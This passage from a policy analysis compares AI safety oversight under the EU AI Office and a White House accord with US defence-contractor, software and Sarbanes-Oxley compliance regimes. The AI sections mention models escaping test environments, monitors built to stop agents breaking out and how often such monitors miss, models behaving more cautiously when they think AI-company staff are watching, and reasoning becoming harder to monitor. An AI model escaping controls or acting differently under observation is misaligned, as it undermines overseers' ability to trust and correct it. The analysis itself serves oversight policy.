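Martino Lena's main criticism is that the Office enforces definitions it has little power over. Providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when they have tested enough. Under the Code, they justify some of these choices but also judge how much justification is enough. She thinks many of these choices are value judgements that companies present as technical method.

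She takes two examples from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. That choice is cautious and defensible because it risks overestimating the model's capabilities rather than underestimating them, but another company could count refusals as failures and report a score that makes its model look much safer. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment. Better science alone would not establish how much loss of monitoring is too much.

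GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds the same problem with biological risks. The rules give providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report these risks, and providers' methods, baselines and formats differ so much that the Office can hardly compare models. Providers have also concentrated on ordinary public releases and given less consistent attention to programmes that offer vetted users greater access.

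The usual reply is that fixed thresholds would soon be out of date. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that the Act relies on objectives and risk assessment so that it can stay relevant as capabilities change. Recent experience supports this, since OpenAI's first Critical rating in cybersecurity came only seven months after its first High one, and the AI Office has to review the Code only every two years. Martino Lena largely accepts the point and calls it overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards.

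The reply works better for tests and capability levels than for how much harm is tolerable. A regulator could set a maximum yearly probability of a mass-casualty event and let providers work out how to show they meet it. Such a limit would not become obsolete when models improved. But nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well enough to enforce it, so for now providers use their own judgement instead.

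Making companies' reports easier to compare would help, and would not require fixing any threshold. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological work, and wants companies to link each capability threshold to a named response. Martino Lena proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where companies make value judgements. Each company would then have to explain its choice at each point, and the Office could see whose choices were outliers.

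The Office has begun to develop its own standards. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a planned system for scoring the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, and by September the EU's cybersecurity agency already had access to Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The Office could use its own results to reject a company's claim to have tested enough.

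The AI Office will need more people to do this often. Soares reports that in July the Office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and that the Commission had asked for 38 more. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, since each Model Report may rest on dozens of judgements that the Office's staff must understand before they can dispute them.

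## The White House accord: committing to a roadmap for controls

The US federal government has so far left AI safety mostly to AI companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six of these companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The signers promised to put safety controls in place and have outsiders check them. In December they agreed on dates for hiring, publishing plans and adopting standards, but set no date by which any control must work.

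Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Other executives, including the head of Microsoft, came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

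### Four layers of controls

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. Each company will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. An internal team will check the controls and fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". An independent committee of the board will receive their reports and make sure the company deals with the findings.

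The controls must cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They must also keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this second requirement to the escapes from test environments that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed in the preceding months.

The promise of internal controls looks like a performance duty, but nobody can enforce it. The National Law Review explains that the accord is not legally binding, imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Trump called it "morally binding". Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that the text describes what companies "should" do, although the signers also declared that each company was "committed to doing this".

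A signer that described an unfinished control as working would therefore face no penalty under the accord. It might still break California law, which bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, presumably in announcements made in Washington as well as in system cards.

The accord also has no procedure for accepting a residual risk and gives nobody the job of deciding whether one is tolerable. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes every problem identified, which makes sense for an unfinished control but not for residual risk.

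### The December deadlines

On December 3, the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the five commitments that the companies put dates on. To see how much these require, suppose one signer runs AI agents on 1,000 test servers and is building a monitor to stop agents that try to break out. The monitor covers 400 of the servers so far.

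| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What this company could truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | "We have appointed a team." The team has no view of 600 servers. |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | "We have signed a contract." The audit has not begun. |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | "Our roadmap has the monitor on every server by the end of 2027." |
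| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | "Our new standard requires a monitor on every server." |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "We tried to arrange a meeting and expect to hold it in March." |

A company "announces" a roadmap by publishing it, whatever state its controls are in. Sputnik, a Russian state agency, quotes the fullest version of the wording in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), which refers to "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls". In September the companies had promised to implement the controls. That promise still stands, but the deadline applies only to the timeline, not to the implementation.

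"Have in place" is a stronger phrase, but it applies to standards that each company can write for itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as writing that the companies must have in place "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The company in the example could adopt its standard on January 31 and fall short of it the same day. A critic might object that a standard nobody meets is not in place in any useful sense. The company would answer that it is phasing the standard in, and the accord gives nobody the authority to settle the argument.

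The commitment to hold a board meeting has the weakest wording. A company need only "aim to" hold one, so it complies if it tries, even if no meeting takes place. This is odd, because a board meeting is much easier to arrange than a working monitor is to build.

The companies have a fair reason for committing to plans first. They could hardly have built every control in the three months after signing, and a company with a hard deadline might have redefined the control to fit what it already had. A published timeline gives outsiders something to check later, but its usefulness depends on the details. The December commitments let a company move its dates and do not require a test of success for each control, although the best entries in Anthropic's roadmap include one. None of the six companies appears to have published a roadmap under the accord in the first days after the meeting.

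The task force must deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counting from October 4, when the task force was announced, the report is due around February 1. That is just after the last deadline, so the task force could use the report to say how the companies did. The signers also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law.

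### What an outside auditor could conclude

Stan points out that the companies must hire an auditor by December 31 but that the audit itself has no deadline. A finished audit could also mean quite different things depending on what the auditor examined.

The auditor might check whether the monitor's design would stop a breakout if it worked as planned. A monitor that reads its logs once a day would fail if an agent could break out in an hour. The auditor might instead check whether the monitor works as planned in practice. Or the auditor might check only that the company did what it said. If the company's roadmap included a promise to monitor 400 servers by January, the auditor could confirm that the company had met that target even if 600 other servers had no monitor.

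Checking the company against its own promises is easiest, because its documents state what to check. Judging the design is harder, because someone must decide which attacks the monitor ought to withstand, and there is no common standard for that, as there is for auditing financial controls. Under the accord's phrase "operating as intended", an auditor can largely avoid the question, since the company decides what it intends. In February, an auditor could have found that OpenAI's internal monitoring operated as intended, even though OpenAI considered it inadequate for preventing harm.

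Tests of operation have their own limits. Suppose the auditor plants 100 simulated breakouts and the monitor stops every one. A monitor that misses 3% of attempts would still get a perfect score with probability

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

so the auditor can be 95% confident only that the monitor misses less than about 3%. If agents made 1,000 real attempts a year, that could still mean up to 30 escapes. The auditor needs a standard to decide whether this is acceptable. The calculation also assumes that real attempts resemble the planted ones.

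Evaluators doubt that assumption. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about behaviour in other settings. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought they were talking to employees of an AI company. An auditor working inside such a company may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that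 they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

The tests still have some value. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models that game their tasks don't do so to pursue a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about safety, though he says it is hard to tell at any given moment whether they are sufficient.

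Evaluators often have too little time to run even the tests they know how to run. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions that several organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five days to test the Astra model and got four. AEF-1 helps readers see whether an evaluator had a fair chance to find problems, but it covers how evaluations are conducted. An auditor would still need a standard for deciding whether a control is good enough.

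### Who counts as independent

According to the National Law Review, the accord's signers did not define who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, which methods to use or what to report, and they did not promise to publish the results. An evaluator chosen and paid by the company can still do meaningful work, but the public may have to rely on the company's account of the findings.

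Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. If an auditor agrees to a narrow scope and reports favourably, customers may take this as an endorsement of the whole system. If the auditor helped design the controls, its objectivity is in doubt. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would probably profit from such rules. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN has a similar interest, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) openly presents a credible audit market as a way to protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones, as well as to protect the public. These interests are a reason to look closely at who would get accreditation,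 but they don't weaken the point about missing criteria, which the National Law Review also makes.

A legal requirement alone would not solve the problem. Illinois has passed a law requiring AI audits, but Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that it describes a profession that does not exist. Accountants have begun to enter the field. Desai reports that the AICPA, the American professional body for accountants, helped launch a service that combines an established examination of security controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

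Anthropic's choice of evaluator shows how hard it is to find one that is both capable and independent. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published eleven days before the accord, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. One of their tasks is to verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. But Accenture was already Anthropic's partner in helping businesses use Claude, and 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*.

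On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they think an evaluator should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and should accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the first condition. Anthropic also pays for the work directly, though it says pooled or government funds should cover it in the long term.

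METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, takes no money from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it uses their models for free, that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with other employees of those companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Robin Bloomfield, whose consultancy assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the people they assess. He is probably right while the field has only a few dozen organisations, so requiring reviewers to disclose ties is more realistic for now than forbidding them.

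### The assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that this work supports its commitments under the accord, so OpenAI can probably claim that it has already met the December deadline for an auditor.

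Apollo will test four claims, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that read like part of a safety case: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Only the last directly concerns a control. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which is closer to a review of design. Goodfire will help to analyse and debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This may well make the models safer, but it is more engineering support than an audit.

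Apollo's terms also determine how much it can tell the public. It may not publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be redacted, including evidence behind a finding, but not just because the finding is unfavourable.

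Critics object most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents alone are as useless to them as none. But he worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them.

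In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks OpenAI's claim to be meeting the accord is plausible, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. The accord is easier to satisfy because its signers never specified how much access an auditor should have.

Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. If they started when OpenAI announced the agreement, they will finish in mid-March 2027, about six weeks after the last of the accord's deadlines.

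## US defence contractors: conditional approval with a closing date

The US government requires much more of its defence contractors than the accord requires of AI developers. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a contractor must show that it protects sensitive government information on its own computers before it can win certain contracts. It can still win one with some required controls missing if those controls are minor, it scores at least 80% of the possible points, and it puts the missing controls in place within 180 days.

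The Defense Department created the programme in a rule, 32 CFR Part 170. The government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), sets out three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements and covers routine contract information not meant for the public. Level 2 has 110 requirements and covers "controlled unclassified information", such as engineering drawings for military parts, which is not secret but still needs protection. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical programmes and technologies.

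The 110 requirements at Level 2 come from NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the government's standards agency. They range from escorting visitors and limiting failed logins to encrypting data and having people ready to handle a break-in. Contractors had to meet these requirements before CMMC existed. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* explains that a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to provide "adequate security", which generally includes everything in NIST SP 800-171. Since November 2020 contractors have also had to score themselves against these requirements, on a scale that CMMC kept, according to McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*. CMMC was meant to check whether the scores were accurate.

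### The plan, the list of gaps and the signature

A contractor at Level 2 needs a system security plan that describes each computer system, what it connects to, and how the contractor meets or intends to meet each requirement. Without an up-to-date plan, nobody can complete the assessment, and the contractor gets no score.

If any requirement is unmet, the contractor also needs a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the remaining tasks, the resources they need and a completion date for each. This is very nearly a plan of action in the full sense, but the rule's definition does not require a named owner for each task. A process for correcting deficiencies is itself one of the 110 requirements, and it is weighted too heavily for a contractor to postpone.

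A senior representative of the contractor, known in the rule as the affirming official, must then sign. This person is responsible for the contractor's compliance and has the authority to vouch for it. The official enters their name, title and a statement in a government database when the contractor first gets a status, when it closes its plan of action, and every year after it reaches final status.

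The statement's wording is awkward for a contractor with open gaps. The official attests that the company has implemented, and will continue to implement, "all applicable CMMC security requirements to their CMMC Status". A contractor with conditional status has, by definition, not implemented all of them. The words "to their CMMC Status" presumably make the statement true anyway, because conditional status requires only that everything outside the plan of action works. But a reader has to look up the status and the plan to learn what the official has vouched for. The affirmation would be clearer if it listed the gaps.

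### Scoring

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it has not met. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* bases the weights on the harm that a missing control could do. A control costs five points if its absence could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of protected information. It costs three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if the effect would be limited or indirect. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of unmet requirements at each weight, then

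score = 110 − 5a − 3b − c

Of the 110 requirements, 42 carry five points, 14 carry three and 51 carry one. The system security plan has no weight because there is no score without it. The remaining two are the only ones that earn partial credit. Multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in a second way besides a password, costs three points if it covers only remote and privileged users and five if it covers nobody. Encryption costs three points if the contractor uses it but the product lacks validation under the federal standard, known as FIPS, and five if there is no encryption. A contractor that met nothing except the security plan would score

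110 − (42 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 2 × 5 + 51 × 1) = 110 − 313 = −203

In all other cases, a requirement is either met or not met. Most requirements have several parts, and a contractor that fails one part fails the whole requirement. Draft policies do not count as evidence, and the rule gives no points for a plan to complete a control later.

### What a contractor may leave unfinished

A contractor that falls short of 110 can get "conditional" status if it meets three conditions on the day of the assessment.

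1. Its score divided by 110 is at least 0.8, which means 88 points or more.
2. No open requirement costs more than one point. The only exception is encryption that the contractor uses but that lacks validation, which costs three.
3. None of six named requirements is open. These cover connections to outside systems, information posted publicly, escorts for visitors, logs of physical access, control of physical access, and the system security plan.

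| Gaps on the day of assessment | Score | Conditional status? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten one-point gaps, none on the list of six | 100 | Yes |
| One missing five-point control, such as a working capability to handle security incidents | 105 | No |
| Multi-factor authentication for remote and privileged users only | 107 | No |
| Visitors without escorts | 109 | No |
| Unvalidated encryption and 19 other deferrable gaps | 88 | Yes |
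| Unvalidated encryption and 20 other deferrable gaps | 87 | No |

So a contractor with 88 points can pass while one with 109 fails. The minimum score serves only to cap the number of small gaps at 22. The other two conditions rule out serious gaps, whatever the total score. Altogether, a contractor must meet 63 specific requirements out of the 110 before it can get any Level 2 status.

Five of the six requirements on the list also apply at Level 1, which does not allow plans of action. Each is worth only one point at Level 2, so without the list a contractor could have deferred them. The other Level 1 requirements are worth three or five points, so the second condition already rules out deferring them. Together, the list and the second condition prevent a contractor from deferring at Level 2 anything it would have to meet immediately at Level 1.

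Fixed weights leave little room for dispute. The Pentagon decided in advance which controls can wait, so a defence contractor has no discretion, whereas under the European Code of Practice a company judges whether its safety argument can do without an unfinished safeguard. The drawback of fixed weights is that a control's importance varies between companies. Weak password rules matter more at a firm where everybody works remotely than at one where staff must pass a guard to reach a keyboard. The formula also adds up gaps as if they were independent, although twenty small weaknesses may together give an intruder a route that none of them would give alone.

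### The 180 days

The Pentagon can award a contract to a company with conditional status, according to the Federal Register notice of the matching purchasing rule. Under Subpart 204.75 of the defence purchasing regulations, the status is current only if it is no more than 180 days old, the contractor's compliance has not changed since it was granted, and an official has affirmed this. Conditional status granted on March 1 would stop being current after August 28.

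By then, the contractor must have fixed every gap and passed a second assessment that covers only those gaps. A contractor that assessed itself the first time checks its own repairs, and one that used an outside assessor must use one again.

If the contractor misses the date, the status expires automatically. The Pentagon can then use its ordinary remedies for breach of contract, and the contractor cannot win further work that requires that level until it earns a new status. The rule does not provide for extensions. Final status lasts three years from the date of the conditional status, so a contractor gains no extra time by finishing late. The rule does not seem to stop a contractor whose status has expired from being assessed again and starting another 180 days. This may be a loophole, but the contractor would be ineligible in the meantime, which should discourage most companies from trying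 it.

Conditional status does not cancel the older contract clause, since Part 170 expressly leaves other security obligations in place. A contractor may therefore be eligible for a contract that requires controls it has not finished implementing. The plan of action formally satisfies only CMMC, although the Pentagon is unlikely to pursue a company over gaps that its own rule allows.

### Faults under repair and gaps that nobody can fix

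Controls that once worked can also break, and some equipment can never meet the requirements. The rule handles both cases separately from unfinished controls.

A "temporary deficiency" is a fault with a feasible fix that is known or already under way. It normally has to arise after the contractor has put the control in place. If a contractor has malware protection on all 400 of its laptops and an update disables it on six, that is a temporary deficiency. If the contractor has installed the protection on only 200 laptops and is still working on the rest, the control is unfinished and the contractor loses five points. The rule makes a narrow exception for problems that arise during installation on "a very limited subset of equipment".

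An "enduring exception" is a system for which full compliance is not feasible. The rule's examples include medical devices, test equipment and systems that must copy the configuration of equipment already in military use. A machine tool might run on old software that no longer receives security updates. The contractor describes the exception in its system security plan, along with any steps it takes to reduce the risk, such as keeping the machine off the network.

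| Kind of gap | Where the contractor records it | Effect on the score | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished control | Plan of action and milestones | Not met, so it loses points | 180 days |
| Temporary deficiency | "Operational" plan of action | Met, if reviews show progress | None |
| Enduring exception | System security plan | Met | None |

The distinction makes sense because every large network has something broken on any given day, and a contractor that lost its status over six laptops would be tempted not to look for faults. Demanding a closing date for a machine that cannot change would also be pointless.

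But both labels are valuable to a contractor. An unfinished five-point control blocks the contract, while the same control with a temporary deficiency scores full marks and has no deadline for repair. The operational plan of action need not include a timetable. An assessor can ask whether the control ever worked and whether repairs are progressing, but in a self-assessment the contractor answers those questions itself.

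Enduring exceptions are close to residual risk, and they are where the rule is weakest on who accepts that risk. An assessor must mark a properly described exception as met, and nobody has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The rule is stronger when a contractor wants to replace a required control with a different one, because the Pentagon's chief information officer must first have agreed that the alternative is equally effective.

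### A plan of action without a fixed date

For a few years, the federal government used a looser kind of plan for the software it bought. President Biden ordered stronger software security in May 2021, after Russian hackers reached several federal agencies through an update to a widely used network tool. In September 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose producers attested that they followed secure development practices. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published the standard form for these attestations in March 2024.

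The producer's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the form. It covered four groups of practices: securing the environment where staff build the software, trying in good faith to keep sources of code trustworthy, tracking where components came from, and checking for vulnerabilities. The signer vouched for these practices but did not claim that any product was free of flaws. Knowingly making a false statement on the form could be a crime.

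A producer that could not attest to every practice could instead tell the agency which ones it could not vouch for, describe what it was doing in the meantime to reduce the risk, and submit a plan of action. If the agency found this satisfactory, it could keep using the software, but it also had to ask the budget office for an extension.

| | Defence contractor under CMMC | Software producer under the federal form |
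|---|---|---|
| What the official signs | The company meets the requirements for its status | The company follows the listed practices |
| Which gaps may stay open | One-point gaps and unvalidated encryption, within limits | Any, if the agency agrees |
| Who accepts them | Nobody case by case, because the rule fixes the conditions | The agency that uses the software |
| When they must close | Within 180 days | By the dates in the producer's plan, subject to the extension |
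| What happens if they stay open | The status expires | The agency decides |

The software form did more to make a named customer responsible for accepting the risk. An agency that ran a harmless scheduling program could be less strict than one that ran the same company's software in a hospital. But this put the burden on officials who often had no practical alternative to the product. An agency that runs its payroll on a program won't stop using it because a plan of action is late.

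The government also had little means of checking the forms. In January 2025, President Biden ordered CISA to verify a sample of them and encouraged officials to refer failures to the Attorney General. President Trump removed those provisions that June, before anyone could tell whether checking would help.

In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the mandate. It argued that the policy imposed an unproven and burdensome process, put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from tailoring their demands to their own risks, and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form if they find it useful. It was fair to say that the form's value was unproven, although the government had dropped the checks that might have provided some proof.

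### Self-assessment in December 2026

CMMC met similar objections six months later. The Pentagon had planned to introduce it in four yearly phases. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, the first began on November 10, 2025 and required contractors to assess themselves at Level 1 or Level 2. In the second phase, due to begin on November 10, 2026, many Level 2 contractors would have needed a certificate from an accredited outside assessor. Level 3 certification would have followed in 2027, and the requirements would have covered all applicable contracts in 2028.

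On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase but kept all the self-assessment requirements of the first, as it announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026). Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reports that a memo of September 3 then made the pause binding on contracting officers. MeriTalk explains that these officers must remove requirements for outside assessments from open solicitations and existing contracts. The first phase therefore still applies in December 2026, a month after the second was due to begin.

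The main reason was cost. Suppliers had told Reuters, in *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*, that compliance was costing them hundreds of thousands of dollars and that they faced long waits for an assessor. Some were thinking of giving up military work. At a House hearing on November 18, reported in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per person, to prepare, pay the assessor and make any necessary fixes.

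He asked the Pentagon to mark more precisely which information needs protection, so that fewer companies would have to meet the standard, rather than to make the standard easier. He said the Pentagon's own task force had reached the same conclusion. Other witnesses described how one sensitive detail can force a supplier to protect a whole package of drawings. Better marking would lower the cost without weakening any control, so it is a more attractive remedy than dropping outside assessments. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause continued.

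Lopez (2026) reports in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, maintained that the change did not weaken the department's focus on cybersecurity. The 110 requirements, the scoring and the 180 days all remain, but the contractor now applies them to itself. It decides whether a control works, whether a fault counts as temporary, and whether it has closed its own plan of action. The Pentagon has promised only "select" government-led assessments during the pause, though their results override the contractor's score.

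The Cyber AB, the body that accredits outside assessors, argues that contractors have tried self-assessment before and that it failed. Travis writes in *The Cyber AB's Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC* that nothing can substitute for verification by a third party. His organisation has an interest in that conclusion because it exists to provide such verification, but contractors' own responses to a survey give it some support. The consulting firm CyberSheath found that only two-thirds of those that had submitted scores in 2026 were very or extremely confident that the scores were accurate, according to Cybersecurity Dive, though the survey may not be representative.

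### Scores that were not true

A contractor that lies about its score risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War. The Act covers anyone who makes a false claim for federal money knowingly, which includes with reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover up to three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim. By comparison, California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. A private person can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The Justice Department has been using the Act against contractors with poor cybersecurity under an initiative it started in 2021.

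The clearest case about a score involves MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts. In January 2021 the company reported a score of 104. In July 2022 its consultant told it that the true score was −142. MORSECORP left the old score in the government's database until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

A score of −142 means the company had lost 252 of the 313 points it could lose. Even if its gaps were all in the most heavily weighted requirements, it must have failed to meet at least 56 of the 110. A company that misread a few requirements might arrive at 104 by honest mistake, but one that failed to meet half of them would be very unlikely to. Whatever MORSECORP believed in 2021, it had the consultant's figure for eleven months before it corrected the record.

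| Settlement | Amount | What the contractor reported | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania State University, October 2024 | $1.25 million | Scores that admitted gaps, with dates for closing them | The dates were misleading and the university did not pursue its plans |
| MORSECORP, March 2025 | $4.6 million | 104 | −142 |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, September 2025 | $875,000 | 98, for a campus-wide system | No such system existed |
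| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, November 2026 | $13 million | Required assessments never submitted | Missing controls, security plans and plans of action |

These cases were settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The amounts depend on contract value and negotiation, so they are a poor guide to how inaccurate a score was.

The Penn State case bears most directly on plans of action. The government objected to what the university had said about the future, not to its scores, since the university had disclosed that some controls were missing. A closing date can be misleading if the signer doesn't really intend to meet it or is doing nothing to get there. A company can therefore still face a fraud claim even if it lists every unfinished control.

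In the Georgia Tech case, the government alleged that the university's score of 98 described an imaginary system and did not apply to any real one that held defence information. A score is meaningful only if the contractor has specified which computers it covers, so the rule requires contractors to define that scope before they assess themselves.

The ILC companies, which make defence and aerospace equipment, paid the largest sum in any public cybersecurity settlement under the Act. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) lists failures at nearly every stage, including not checking a cloud provider and not writing or updating security plans. Ten days after that settlement, Johnson Controls and two subsidiaries agreed to pay $5 million over allegations of inadequate documentation and poor control of access to protected information. Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements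 Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) concludes that enforcement will continue while the Pentagon reviews CMMC.

All five cases began with whistleblowers. ILC's was its former director of cybersecurity. The risk of a whistleblower is a strong deterrent in a company where several people know the true score, but a weak one in a five-person firm where the owner is also the affirming official. The temptation to misreport is greatest for a contractor missing a single five-point control. Reporting the gap would leave it with 105 points and no contract, while marking the control as met would give it a perfect score that an outsider may never check during the pause.

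## Company accounts and air permits: complying by reporting a failure

A defence contractor that admits to one serious gap cannot win the contract, but under US securities law a company that announces a failure in its financial controls can keep its shares on the market and file its reports as before. Similarly, under the Clean Air Act, a large polluting plant that exceeds a limit can still get its operating permit if its operator reports the violation and files a plan with dates for ending it. In both fields, an honest report satisfies the duty to report, but the company remains in breach of its duty to have working controls or to keep within the limit.

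### What executives sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals at large companies. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the two officers state that:

- they have reviewed the report;
- as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing that readers would need in order not to be misled;
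- as far as they know, the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that important information reaches the officers, have evaluated them within the previous 90 days, and give their conclusions in the report;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls.

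An executive deceived by subordinates may therefore sign a false report without lying. But an executive who has arranged never to hear bad news cannot truthfully sign the statement about controls.

The law firm FaegreBD (2002) told clients that section 906 of the Act requires a second written certification from the same two officers. Signing it while knowing that the report falls short is a crime. If misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, section 304 also requires both officers to repay any bonuses they received in the 12 months after the faulty accounts came out, along with any profits from selling the company's shares in that time (govinfo, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, 2002).

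Section 404 concerns the controls themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, defines internal control over financial reporting as a process that gives "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts are reliable. Under eCFR's *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures*, this process includes keeping accurate records, making payments only with proper authorisation, and catching any theft large enough to matter to the accounts. A typical control is a rule that nobody may approve a payment they requested themselves. "Reasonable assurance" allows some risk to remain. For example, two dishonest employees could still approve each other's requests.

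Each year, management must say whether these controls were effective on the last day of the financial year. Larger companies must also publish an outside auditor's opinion on the controls. A newly public company can omit both from its first annual report, but it must tell readers so.

### One weakness is enough

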